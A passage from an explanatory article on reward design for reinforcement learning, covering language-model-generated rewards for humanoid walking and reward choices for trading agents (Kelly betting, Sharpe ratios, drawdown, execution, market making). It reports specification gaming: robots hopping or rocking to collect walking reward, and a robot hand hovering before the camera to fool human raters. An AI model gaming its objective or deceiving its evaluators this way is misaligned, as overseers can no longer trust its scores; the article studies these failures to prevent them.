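The team also measured how closely the generated rewards resembled the benchmark designers' reference rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards were much closer than random ones from the start, but further rounds did not bring them closer, and closeness did not predict how well a policy scored. The searches found better policies without recovering the reference rewards.

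### Nine high scores and no natural walk

To find out what the scores meant, two people watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated each clip for completion, meaning whether the robot did the task, and on most tasks for naturalness, meaning whether it did the task the way the rater expected. Of the 67 clips of learned policies on the HumanoidBench tasks, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward. The robots flailed, and the raters judged all nine clips unnatural. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for walking and crawling, 70 were the lowest possible.

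To test whether the strange gaits were an accident of training, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies.

The reference reward for walking multiplies three scores, one each for posture, moving at 1 metre per second and low effort. Hopping backwards can satisfy all three. A simplified speed score shows how rocking back and forth could also earn points. Suppose the score is 1 whenever the robot moves forward at 1 metre per second or more, and 0 whenever it moves back. A robot that moves forward at 1 metre per second for three quarters of the time, and back at 3 metres per second for the rest, ends where it started and collects 75 per cent of the points. The bicycle that rode in circles used the same loophole. Scoring the average speed over the whole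 run would close it for the rocking robot, but the hopping robot would keep its points.

The study has several weaknesses. Both raters were authors of the paper, so they knew the study's purpose, though not which method had produced each clip. On clips they both rated, their rankings agreed well for completion (a correlation of 0.83) and much less for naturalness (0.54). One language model wrote all the rewards, and there were only two humanoid tasks. The team chose clips to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 is not an estimate of how often a search produces a high-scoring policy.

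These weaknesses matter less for the main finding than they might seem to, because the disagreement about naturalness came mostly from robot arms, where it is hard to say what a natural movement would be. On the humanoid tasks, the raters agreed almost unanimously and marked every rating as high-confidence. The hand-written policies are even stronger evidence, because a robot that rocks in place is not walking, however people judge its style. No one has tested how a wider public would rate the learned gaits.

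### Speed has a sensor and naturalness does not

A simulator has variables for the robot's speed and the height of its torso, but none for how closely its gait resembles a person's. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) says that reward tuning relies on experience because the field has no quantitative standard for a robot's gait. The paper takes a step towards one by comparing a humanoid with people at 28 walking speeds. This matters because an unnatural gait can intimidate people, make an annoying noise and wear out parts of the feet.

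A humanoid also has many joints, so it can reach a given speed in many ways. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives this as a reason training often produces lopsided or unstable gaits. Under a reward for speed and height, gaits that match on both score the same, and small differences elsewhere determine which one the robot learns. In the four-term humanoid reward, running every motor at full torque lowers the reward by about 0.27 points per step. A frantic hop at full torque and 1.25 metres per second would therefore score slightly more than a walk at 1 metre per second that used no effort.

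Automating the design doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still chooses the score that guides the search. On HumanoidBench, Eureka and most of the other methods ranked candidates by the reference reward. Claude could have written a reward with a term for every feature of a human walk, and the search would still have dropped it if another candidate's policy scored higher by hopping. RDA and ERA-U avoid the reference reward, but they use the image model to judge how fully the robot completed the task, which it can do unnaturally. The BIRD team expects stronger language models to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

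### Copying recorded human motion

The most direct remedy is to record people walking and reward the robot for matching them. The designer then only has to measure how far the robot's motion is from an example of a natural walk, rather than define what makes a walk natural. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* describes training on about 102 million frames of human motion at 50 frames per second, or roughly 570 hours. Its tracking terms use the same bell-shaped curve as a reward for following a commanded velocity, with a tolerance σ for each kind of error.

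The table lists the tracking and survival terms. The last column gives the approximate points for a robot that copies every movement of a person walking at 1 metre per second but stays on the spot, once the person is a metre ahead.

| Term | Weight | Tolerance σ | Marching in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the pelvis | 0.5 | 0.3 m | 0.5 |
| Positions of body parts | 1.0 | 0.3 m | 0 |
| Rotations of body parts | 1.0 | 0.4 rad | 1.0 |
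| Linear velocities of body parts | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 0.37 |
| Angular velocities of body parts | 1.0 | 3.14 rad/s | 1.0 |
| Survival | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | | 3.87 |

The reward also subtracts 0.1 times the squared change in action and 10 points for each joint outside its limits.

Marching in place still earns 70 per cent of the maximum reward, losing points only for position and linear velocity. Some earlier trackers compared only the robot's pose, not its position in the room. The reward's designers warn that walking forward and marching in place can then look nearly identical, so they measure every body part in the room's coordinates. But this means a robot that falls a step behind loses position points even if its gait is perfect.

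The designer still has to choose the weights. *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025) uses a recorded walk to train a humanoid with extra limbs attached, on the principle "Survive First, Imitate Later". Its five imitation weights add up to 0.22, and its survival reward is 5 per step. In the table above, the tracking weights add up to 4.5 and survival counts for 1. Both robots could be described as imitating people, but the one with extra limbs loses almost no reward if it abandons the human gait whenever its balance is in doubt.

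The designer must also fit the recording to the robot, a process called retargeting. A person's legs have different proportions and a wider range of motion, so a copied joint angle may put a foot through the floor. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* retargeted human recordings to two humanoids and removed infeasible movements by hand. For a four-legged robot, it dropped recordings of a dog that bent its spine too far, because the robot's spine doesn't bend. The reward then compares the robot's motion with the edited recording, so mistakes in the editing become part of the goal.

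Tracking recorded motion seems the best remedy for a robot that should walk like a person on ordinary floors, because a hop or a flail loses points in several reward terms at once. It helps less when the recordings don't include the kind of walking needed, such as walking on ice or with a heavy load. The designer then needs more recordings or has to return to hand-written terms.

### Learning a style from recordings

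A robot that has to match a particular pose at a particular moment can't easily adapt its steps to a staircase. An adversarial motion prior loosens this requirement by training a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish short stretches of recorded human motion from the robot's own. The robot gets more reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as recorded human motion, so it can vary its steps as long as they resemble human ones in general.

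*TAGA* (2026), which describes a humanoid that looks ahead as it crosses rough terrain, adds this style reward to an ordinary task reward:

total reward = task reward + η × style reward.

The task reward in *TAGA* still contains terms for posture, joints and contact with the ground, so the style reward supplements the hand-written list. The designer must also choose η (eta), the weight of the style reward relative to the task reward. Suppose a robot is told to run. A true run earns 1.0 for the task but only 0.3 for style, because most of the recordings show walking. A fast walk earns 0.8 for the task and 0.9 for style. The run scores higher only if 1.0 + 0.3η is greater than 0.8 + 0.9η, so η must be below one third.

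*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this risk for a real robot that learned to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. The researchers expect that too strong a style reward would turn running into a smooth fast walk, without the moments when both feet are off the ground. The movement would look more regular but would not be the gait the operator asked for. A designer who wants several gaits may therefore need a different η for each, or recordings that contain enough running.

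### Charging for energy

Human walking uses little energy, so a designer might expect a penalty on energy use to lead a robot towards it. Passive walkers offer some support for this. These simple machines have no motors but can walk down a gentle slope just by letting their legs swing, and versions with small motors can walk efficiently on level ground.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) suggests that an energy penalty alone is not enough. Rewards for the task as a whole don't directly teach the robot how one step should lead into the next, so it may never find an efficient gait. The paper proposes starting training under conditions that favour passive swinging, which makes such gaits easier to discover.

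A designer who penalises energy use has to decide how to measure it. Suppose a robot uses 50 watts to stand, 150 watts to walk at 0.5 metres per second and 200 watts to walk at 1 metre per second. A penalty on energy per second is lowest for standing, followed by the slow walk and then the fast one. If the penalty is on energy per metre, the fast walk does better than the slow one because it uses 200 joules per metre instead of 300. Standing has no finite energy per metre because the robot covers no distance.

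The gait that uses the least energy may not look human. A robot's legs differ from a person's in weight and joints, and have motors instead of muscles, so the most efficient way to move them could be a shuffle. Penalizing energy use is a good way to extend battery life and discourage flailing. It may also help produce a human-looking walk, but it isn't enough on its own.

### Ruling out particular failures

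A designer can also forbid an unwanted gait, usually by ending the episode, as the simulated humanoid's torso-height rule does. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Batra's team had assumed that no robot could travel with its feet in the air the whole time. The humanoid immediately fell over and glided along on its hips, holding up its torso and hands, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

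The height rule takes one line of code and prevents that gait and others like it. It doesn't stop an upright robot from hopping backwards. The designer could also require the robot to face the way it travels and to alternate its feet, but each rule covers only a failure that somebody has thought of.

Correcting a reward function can lead to another exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to breed jumping creatures by scoring the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and sometimes got tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better without jumping. They grew a heavy head on a long pole, kicked off and fell head first, which swung the bottom block high into the air.

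With a hard constraint, the designer has to choose a threshold and accept losing any useful behaviour that crosses it. A robot that must keep its torso above 1 metre can't learn to crawl under a table or recover from a deep stumble. Constraints work best for ruling out things that are never acceptable, such as the head hitting the floor, but they work badly as a definition of good walking.

### Asking people to compare clips

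People can often recognise a natural walk without being able to define it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train an agent using this ability. The agent starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A network called a reward model learns to score each moment in line with these choices. The agent trains on those scores while the person keeps comparing new clips.

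The usual formula for fitting the reward model turns the difference between two clips into a probability:

P(person prefers A) = 1/(1 + exp(R_B − R_A)).

R_A and R_B are the total rewards the model gives to clips A and B. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 88 per cent. If the person picks B, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap.

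The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some tasks. They also found that comparing short clips took people only slightly longer than comparing single moments and taught the model much more. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do double backflips from only 300 comparisons. A reward model that used only the latest step failed to teach the trick because it had no record of the turns already completed.

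A single preference can combine several judgements, since one clip may show a faster walk and the other a smoother one. *MAPL* describes training a separate scoring model for each objective and combining the scores. This makes each question clearer, but the designer still has to choose the objectives and the rule for combining them, much as with hand-written reward terms.

Agents can exploit a person's judgement too. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding it. The team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The camera angle also affects the reward for a walking robot, because a side view could hide crossing feet or a swaying body.

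The choice of judge also matters. The two BIRD raters worked on the same project and often disagreed about naturalness, and an older person who has to share a corridor with the robot may disagree with both. Replacing people with an image model would make comparisons cheap, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found this kind of judge least reliable on the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

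Some qualities of a movement, such as its force, don't appear on video. In one of the care tasks, a policy that scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The BIRD team recommends giving an image model the measurements it needs to judge the task, such as the robot's velocity when the task is about speed. A designer who uses human judges could likewise show them the force of each footstep beside the clip.

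## Writing a reward for a trading agent

Profit is much easier to measure than the naturalness of a gait, because a program can add up an account at any moment without a person having to judge the result. Silver suggests a positive reward for each dollar in the bank, but the designer must still decide which dollars count, when they count, and how much risk the agent may take to earn them.

### Which dollars count

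*Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) uses about the simplest reward available. Each day its agents divide an account between cash and either 28 large American shares or 22 currencies. The reward is the change in the account's total value after trading costs, with every holding counted at its current price (marked to market). Training includes no penalty for risk.

Even small trading costs can turn a gain into a loss. Go and colleagues charge 0.1 per cent of the total change in portfolio weights, including cash. Moving a $10,000 account from cash into a single share changes two weights by 100 per cent each, so it costs $20. If the share then rises by 0.15 per cent, the agent makes $15 before costs but loses $5 after them. An agent trained on profit before costs would make this trade at every opportunity, and the account would shrink.

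A flat percentage is a simplification, because a large order moves the price against the trader. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) cite evidence that the price moves in proportion to the square root of the order's share of daily volume. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of a day's volume might move the price by 0.2 per cent, and an order four times as large by 0.4 per cent. When they replaced a flat fee with costs that rise with order size, one agent's trading costs fell from $200,000 to $8,000 a day.

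The designer could instead count a profit or loss only when the agent sells. Suppose the agent holds two shares, one $100 above its purchase price and the other $300 below. Marked to market, they have a combined loss of $200. If only sales count, the agent can sell the first share now for a reward of 100 and keep the second until the account closes in a year. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per trading day, a $300 loss 252 trading days away counts as only about $24, or 8 per cent of the full amount. This teaches the agent to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

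The designer must also decide how to reward the agent for holding cash. Go and colleagues count cash as earning nothing, so an agent that expects a share to return 3 per cent a year will prefer the share to cash, even if a real investor could get 4 per cent from government bills. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998), Moody and Saffell pay their agent the bill rate whenever it stays out of the market.

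The discount factor, γ, also matters because it sets how far ahead the agent looks. If a trade costs $20 today and earns $2 a day from then on, the discounted gains are worth 2/(1 − γ), which is $40 when γ is 0.95 and about $13 when γ is 0.85. An agent with γ at 0.85 refuses the trade, even though the trade pays for itself in ten days.

### Profit or the logarithm of wealth

Rewarding a trading agent for its total profit can make it reckless. Suppose an agent starts with $100 and can repeat an even-money bet that it wins 60 per cent of the time. Each dollar it stakes earns 20 cents on average, so an agent that maximises expected profit stakes everything in every round.

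This multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 a round, to $619 after ten rounds. But the agent goes broke unless it wins all ten bets. The probability of that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, and it would then have $102,400.

The usual alternative is the log return, log(new wealth/old wealth). If the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth, its expected reward per round is

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when f is 0.2. Staking 20 per cent gives an expected reward of 0.020, equivalent to growth of about 2 per cent a round.

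| Stake | Growth per round | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $122 | $116 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $148 | $122 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $216 | $98 |
| 100% | Ruin | $619 | $0 |

*Growth is calculated from the expected log return. The agent starts with $100.*

With a 40 per cent stake, expected wealth more than doubles in ten rounds, but the median result is a small loss, because a few long winning runs account for most of the average.

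The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no training program can use as a reward. The designer therefore has to cap the stake or substitute a finite penalty for ruin, and the penalty must be large enough to make staking everything worse than the 20 per cent stake. With a penalty of 0.5, staking everything on the last round has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.22, more than ten times that of the 20 per cent stake.

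The 20 per cent rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which analysed a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. Kelly argued that wealth multiplies from bet to bet, so the logarithms of the returns add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Over a long enough run, about 60 per cent of the bets win and the average log return settles at the value of the formula. With probability one, a gambler who stakes 20 per cent eventually gets ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead. The argument does not assume that the gambler dislikes risk.

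Kelly also described a case where the logarithm is the wrong choice. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and he may not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected profit. Moody and Saffell make the same distinction for traders. Profits add up when every trade is for a fixed number of shares or contracts, and they multiply when the trader invests a fixed fraction of accumulated wealth. So profit is a reasonable reward for a trading desk that has a fixed position limit and hands over its profits each month, while a fund that reinvests needs something like the log return.

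### The investor's own attitude to risk

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades objecting to the argument that investors should maximise the logarithm because it wins in the long run. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), first published in 1971, he accepts that Kelly's gambler is virtually certain to end a long run with more money, but denies that this makes the strategy best for everybody, however long the run.

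Samuelson's counterexample uses investors whose utility is a power of their wealth W. In the 60 per cent bet, an investor with utility √W does best by staking 38 per cent of W in each round, while a more cautious investor with utility −1/W does best by staking 10 per cent. These stakes are the same whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten thousand, so they never approach Kelly's 20 per cent. The cautious investor knows that Kelly's gambler will probably finish richer, but gives more weight to the runs in which that gambler does badly. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 paper, Samuelson describes himself as someone who acts "to meet my own tastes for risk".

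*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly's rule as a practical method but agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. Ziemba illustrates one of them with a simulation of 700 bets that each return $1.14 on average per dollar staked. The investor starts with $1,000 and stakes either the amount that maximises expected log wealth or half that amount.

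| Result over 1,000 runs | Full Kelly stake | Half Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that ended with a profit | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Some clients would choose the first column and some the second. Nothing in the mathematics says that either group is mistaken.

Samuelson's objection seems decisive for reward design. A log-return reward commits the client to one particular attitude to risk, so the designer should ask the client first. Kelly's argument is still a good reason not to use plain profit as the reward when the money will be reinvested. A designer could show the client a table like the one above, find a utility function u that fits the client's answers, and reward each step with u(new wealth) − u(old wealth). For most utility functions, the reward for a given percentage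 gain depends on how much money the agent already has, so the agent has to observe its wealth.

### Turning the Sharpe ratio into a daily reward

Clients rarely talk about utility functions and are more likely to compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, the ratio of average return to standard deviation. This ratio is hard to use as a training reward because it is calculated over a whole period. Giving the agent this reward once a year would make it very sparse.

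Moody and Saffell's solution, the differential Sharpe ratio, measures how much the latest return changes a running version of the ratio. Let A be a running average of returns and B a running average of squared returns. When a new return R arrives, the program moves both averages a small fraction η (eta) of the way towards it:

new A = A + η(R − A)

new B = B + η(R² − B).

The variance is B − A², so the running Sharpe ratio, leaving out the risk-free rate, is

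S = A/√(B − A²).

The new ratio depends on η. Its rate of change with η, at η = 0, comes from differentiating the numerator and the denominator separately. Writing ΔA for R − A and ΔB for R² − B, this is

D = ΔA/(B − A²)^½ − ½A(ΔB − 2AΔA)/(B − A²)^(3/2).

Putting both terms over the same denominator cancels the A²ΔA terms and leaves

D = (BΔA − ½AΔB)/(B − A²)^(3/2).

The agent receives D as its reward. For small η, the ratio changes by about ηD at each step, so the rewards add up to roughly the total change in the ratio divided by η. The value of η also determines how quickly older returns lose weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses 1/252, where 252 is the number of trading days in a year, so a return from a year ago counts about 37 per cent as much as today's.

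Suppose A is 0.001 and B is 0.000101. The variance is then 0.0001, the standard deviation is 1 per cent a day, and the running ratio is 0.1. A return of 2 per cent gives ΔA = 0.019 and ΔB = 0.000299, so

D = (0.000101 × 0.019 − 0.0005 × 0.000299)/0.000001 ≈ 1.77.

The table gives the reward for this and three other returns. The last column is the actual change in the running ratio when η is 1/252, multiplied by 252 to put it on the same scale.

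| Day's return | Reward D | Actual change × 252 |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | −2.27 | −2.25 |
| 2% | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 10.1% | 5.05 | 4.64 |
| 25% | −6.05 | 1.79 |

The agent loses 6.05 points for a gain of 25 per cent, the same as for a loss of 4.8 per cent. The gain raises the average return, but it raises the variance by more. Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* that once the return exceeds B/A, which is 10.1 per cent here, each extra dollar of profit reduces the reward. Above about 20.2 per cent, the reward is negative. They call this counter-intuitive to investors and use a quadratic utility instead. A quadratic utility also falls once returns are high enough, but the designer sets that point by choosing the level of risk aversion.

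The last column of the table suggests that the Sharpe ratio is blamed too much for penalising large gains. After a 25 per cent gain the actual running ratio rises from 0.100 to 0.107, and it would fall only after a gain of more than about 33 per cent. The formula for D is a straight-line approximation that works well except on days with extreme returns. This may never matter for a diversified fund, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that trades options or very volatile shares.

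Small changes in the code also affect how the reward treats large gains. Abbade and Costa divide by a standard deviation that already includes the latest return, which limits how extreme any single day can look. With the same starting averages and a memory of 252 days, their version gives a reward of about 1.71 for a 2 per cent return, 4.88 for 10.1 per cent and 4.42 for 25 per cent. The largest gain still gets a smaller reward than the middle one, but it is no longer scored like a loss.

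*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) objects more generally that an agent trained on the differential version does not learn to maximise the true ratio, and proposes a method that estimates the exact ratio over a whole run. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also trains on the exact ratio. Its agents clearly beat those trained on the differential version in the years used for training, though over-fitting to those years remained a problem. A simple exact reward is the actual change in the ratio at each step. The agent then maximises the average of the ratios from separate runs, because a reward can express that average but not the ratio for all runs pooled together.

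Some investors object to any measure that counts gains as risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) tests a version that replaces the standard deviation with the downside deviation, which is the square root of the average squared loss, with every gain counted as zero. For any positive return, the same differentiation gives a reward of (R − ½A) divided by the downside deviation, so bigger gains always earn a bigger reward. If the downside deviation is 0.7 per cent, a 2 per cent gain earns 2.8 points and a 25 per cent gain earns 35.6.

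None of these ratios determines how much money to put at risk. In the 60 per cent bet, a stake of f has a mean return of 0.2f and a standard deviation of 0.98f, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.204 whether the agent stakes 1 per cent of its wealth or all of it. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average log return by the standard deviation of the log return. For the same bet, this ratio falls steadily as the stake rises, so the recommended stake is zero. A designer who uses a ratio as the reward needs a separate rule for position size, such as a borrowing limit or a volatility target.

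### Penalties for drawdown and turnover

The Sharpe ratio and the downside version also ignore the order in which returns arrive. Suppose a portfolio loses 1 per cent on each of ten days and gains 1 per cent on each of ten others. If losses and gains alternate, it is never much more than 1 per cent below its highest value. If the losses come first, it falls by 9.6 per cent, and clients may withdraw their money before the gains begin. Designers who want to discourage such falls penalise the drawdown, the fall from the highest value so far. Three papers from 2026 do so in different ways.

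**Increases in drawdown.** Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, train an agent to divide its money between a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index and cash. It can also sell the fund short, which means betting on a fall. The reward is

r = log return − λ × (increase in drawdown) − 0.02(w − w*)² − 0.0015 × |change in w|.

Here w is the fraction of the account in the fund and w* is a target for that fraction, which a fixed rule calculates from recent trends and volatility. The weight λ is 0.05 when volatility is normal. It rises to 0.125 when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares, is three standard deviations above its average for the past year, and drops to zero when the VIX is two standard deviations below that average.

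Duong and Huynh penalize only increases in drawdown, so the agent is not penalized repeatedly for an old fall. They give no matching reward when the portfolio recovers. This is essential because otherwise the penalties and rewards over a run would cancel except for the final drawdown, much as terms cancel in potential-based shaping, and the portfolio's path would hardly matter.

With these weights, though, the drawdown term is weak. When the portfolio drops 2 per cent from its peak, the log return is −0.0202 and the penalty adds only 0.001 on a normal day. The target term is much stronger. The system blends the agent's choice with w*, giving w* a weight of 60 per cent, so if the agent chooses cash in a calm, rising market where w* is 1, the account is still 60 per cent invested. The remaining gap of 0.4 reduces the reward by 0.02 × 0.4², or 0.0032, per day. An index that grows by 8 per cent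 a year has an average daily log return of about 0.0003, a tenth of that. Most of what this agent learns about risk probably comes from the fixed rule, and Duong and Huynh describe their method as a hybrid of a rule and a learned policy.

Abbade and Costa subtract a multiple of the squared increase in drawdown from their differential Sharpe reward. Squaring penalises a sudden fall more than a gradual one of the same size, though a client who ends up 10 per cent down may not care how long the fall took. A 10-point fall in one day adds 0.01 to the penalty before weighting, while a fall of 1 point a day for ten days adds 0.001 in total.

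**The level of drawdown.** Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, charge for the squared drawdown itself on every day that the portfolio is below its peak:

r = 0.0001 × (change in wealth/starting wealth) − 0.1 × drawdown².

This is a good match for a client who stays unhappy until the money is back. But the two weights are badly out of proportion. A gain of 1 per cent of starting wealth adds 0.000001 to the reward, while a single day at 10 per cent below the peak subtracts 0.001, a thousand times as much. By this formula, the best policy is to hold almost only cash. The trained agent did not do this, and at one point in testing it was 42.5 per cent below its peak. Either the code scales the two terms differently from the printed formula, or training did not find the best policy under that formula.

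Penalties on turnover, the amount of buying and selling, are simpler. Duong and Huynh already deduct a trading cost of 0.1 per cent from the account, and the turnover term deducts a further 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent, from the reward for moving the whole account from cash into the fund. The agent therefore behaves as if trading cost about two and a half times as much as it does. This can be sensible if the designer suspects real costs will be higher, but it also makes the agent slow to leave a bad position.

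All of these terms depend on the past, so the agent should observe the parts of the past they use. Moody and Saffell pointed this out for trading costs in 1998. Whether a share is worth holding tomorrow depends on whether the agent holds it today, so their agent receives its previous position as an input. Go and colleagues also include costs in the reward, but their agents observe only market data. Such an agent can learn to trade less in general, but it can't determine which portfolio would be cheap to reach from its current one.

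An agent trained with a drawdown penalty needs as input either its peak and current wealth or just its current drawdown, which is enough to calculate the next drawdown once the day's return is known. Duong and Huynh include both the drawdown and the current weight among their agent's 13 inputs. Yerra and Allam's 421 inputs include cash, prices and holdings but not the peak. The inputs therefore don't distinguish an account worth $100,000 that peaked at $100,000 from one that peaked at $125,000, although the daily penalty is 0 in the first case and 0.004 in the second. With a differential Sharpe reward, the missing inputs would be the running averages A and B.

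### Executing orders and making markets

The agents described so far decide what to own. Many trading programs have a narrower job, and profit would be the wrong reward for them.

An execution agent receives an order, such as to sell 10,000 shares by the end of the day, and decides how to split it up. Somebody else is responsible for the decision to sell. If the agent's reward were the money it received, it would do well when the market rose and badly when the market fell, for reasons unrelated to its skill. The usual score is the implementation shortfall, which is the value of the order at the price when somebody decided to sell, minus the money the sale brought in. If the price was $50 at the decision and the agent sells half the shares at $49.90 and half at $49.70, it receives $498,000 instead of $500,000, a shortfall of 0.4 per cent.

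Selling quickly pushes the price down, and selling slowly leaves the unsold shares exposed to the market. The standard approach, which Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss developed around 2000, is to minimise

expected cost + λ × variance of cost.

Suppose selling everything at once costs $4,000. Selling in two halves costs $2,000 on average, but the price may move in between, so the total cost has a standard deviation of $1,500 and a variance of 2.25 million. With λ at 0.0005, splitting the order scores 2,000 + 1,125 = 3,125, which is better than 4,000 for selling at once. With λ at 0.001, splitting scores 4,250, so selling at once is better. As with the Kelly stake, λ should come from the client.

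Two simple schedules serve as comparisons. TWAP sells the same amount in each interval, and VWAP sells in proportion to the market's trading volume. Some clients use the volume-weighted average price as the benchmark instead of the price when the decision to sell was made, which can hide the cost of a very large order. If the agent sells at $49.50 and accounts for half the day's volume while everyone else trades at $49.90, the average is $49.70, and the agent appears to have lost 20 cents a share instead of 40.

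Spreading the score over the steps takes care. Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026), in *TT-DAC-PS*, give a typical formula in which U is the expected cost plus weighted risk of selling the shares that remain:

r = (U before the step − U after the step)/U before the step.

Without the division, the rewards would always add up to the initial U, whatever the agent did, and the agent would learn nothing from them. With the division, the total depends on the schedule. An agent that sells everything in one step gets 1 point. If it first cuts U from 100 to 50 and then to 0, it gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and if it cuts U from 100 to 10 and then to 0, it gets 1.9. So this reward on its own favours selling most of the order immediately and leaving a little for later, and it has no term for the price the agent received. Zaznov and colleagues limit the share of market volume that the agent can take in each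 step, which prevents it from selling nearly everything at once. They judge the trained agent by implementation shortfall, and it would be safer to base the reward on that too, with a penalty for each sale below the decision price and another for the risk of holding unsold shares.

A market maker continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. If it buys 100 shares at $99.95 and sells them at $100.05, it makes $10. But buyers and sellers don't always arrive at the same time. If it buys 100 shares and the price drops by a dollar before it can sell them, it loses about $95, nearly ten times the $10 it would have made.

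An agent rewarded for the change in its account value may find it easier to speculate than to make a market. On a day when the price rises by $2, simply holding 1,000 shares makes $2,000, as much as buying and selling 20,000 shares at a 10-cent spread. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for inventory:

r = change in account value − φq².

Here q is the number of shares held (or owed, if the agent has sold more than it bought) and φ (phi) is a weight. With φ at 0.001, holding 100 shares lowers the reward by 10 points per step, and holding 1,000 lowers it by 1,000. The agent learns to lower both of its prices when it holds too many shares, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. If φ is too high, the agent may avoid trading by offering prices that nobody accepts. A designer can also leave gains on inventory out of the reward while still counting losses, so that the agent can earn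 reward only from the spread. In every version, the agent has to observe its own inventory.

### Matching the reward to the client

Most of these rewards are reasonable for some type of client. For each reward, the table lists that client, the defect a designer should expect, and what the agent has to observe besides market data.

| Reward | Client it suits | Known defect | Agent must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
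| Profit after costs | A desk that trades fixed amounts and hands over its profits | Stakes everything on a good bet if it can reinvest | Current holdings |
| Log return | A fund that reinvests for decades and accepts large swings | Imposes one attitude to risk, and ruin needs a special rule | Current holdings |
| Change in the client's utility | An investor who can say which risks they would take | Depends on answers that the client may find hard to give | Current wealth |
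| Differential Sharpe ratio | A manager whose clients compare Sharpe ratios | Subtracts points for very large gains, and doesn't set position size | Running averages of returns and squared returns |
| Differential downside ratio | An investor who minds losses but not large gains | Treats a long slide like scattered losses | Running averages of returns and squared losses |
| Log return with a drawdown penalty | A fund whose clients leave after a large fall | Does little if weak, and favours cash if strong | Current drawdown |
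| Profit or log return with a turnover penalty | A fund with high or uncertain trading costs | Slow to leave a bad position | Current holdings |
| Minus shortfall and risk | An institution selling a large block of shares | Ignores whether the sale was wise | Unsold shares and time left |
| Account gain minus inventory penalty | A market-making firm | Speculates if the penalty is low, and stops trading if it is high | Inventory |

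## What a profit reward leaves out

A reward can match the client's wishes and still produce a bad trading agent. The simulator may not behave like the market, and future prices may not resemble those in the training data. Profit also measures only what the trader gains, so it leaves out any harm to other people who depend on the market for fair prices.

### Trades that move prices

Most trading agents learn in a backtest, a simulation that replays historical prices. Those prices stay the same however much the agent buys, so the simulator has to add the cost of large orders separately. A common shortcut is a flat fee of 0.1 per cent. Abbade and Costa compared this with a model in which the cost depends on order size.

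In their impact model, each trade costs 0.05 per cent for the spread, plus a charge that grows with the stock's volatility and with the order's share of the day's trading volume. Doubling an order doubles this charge per share and so quadruples the total. Part of the price change carries over and halves every five days, so an agent that keeps buying the same stock pays more each time.

They trained agents with five learning algorithms on shares from the Nasdaq 100 index, using prices from 2010 onwards and keeping 2025 for the final test. The table gives test returns for two of the algorithms, PPO and TD3, in two tasks.

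| Task | Algorithm | Flat fee | Impact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling shares | PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Buying and selling shares | TD3 | 24% | 30% |
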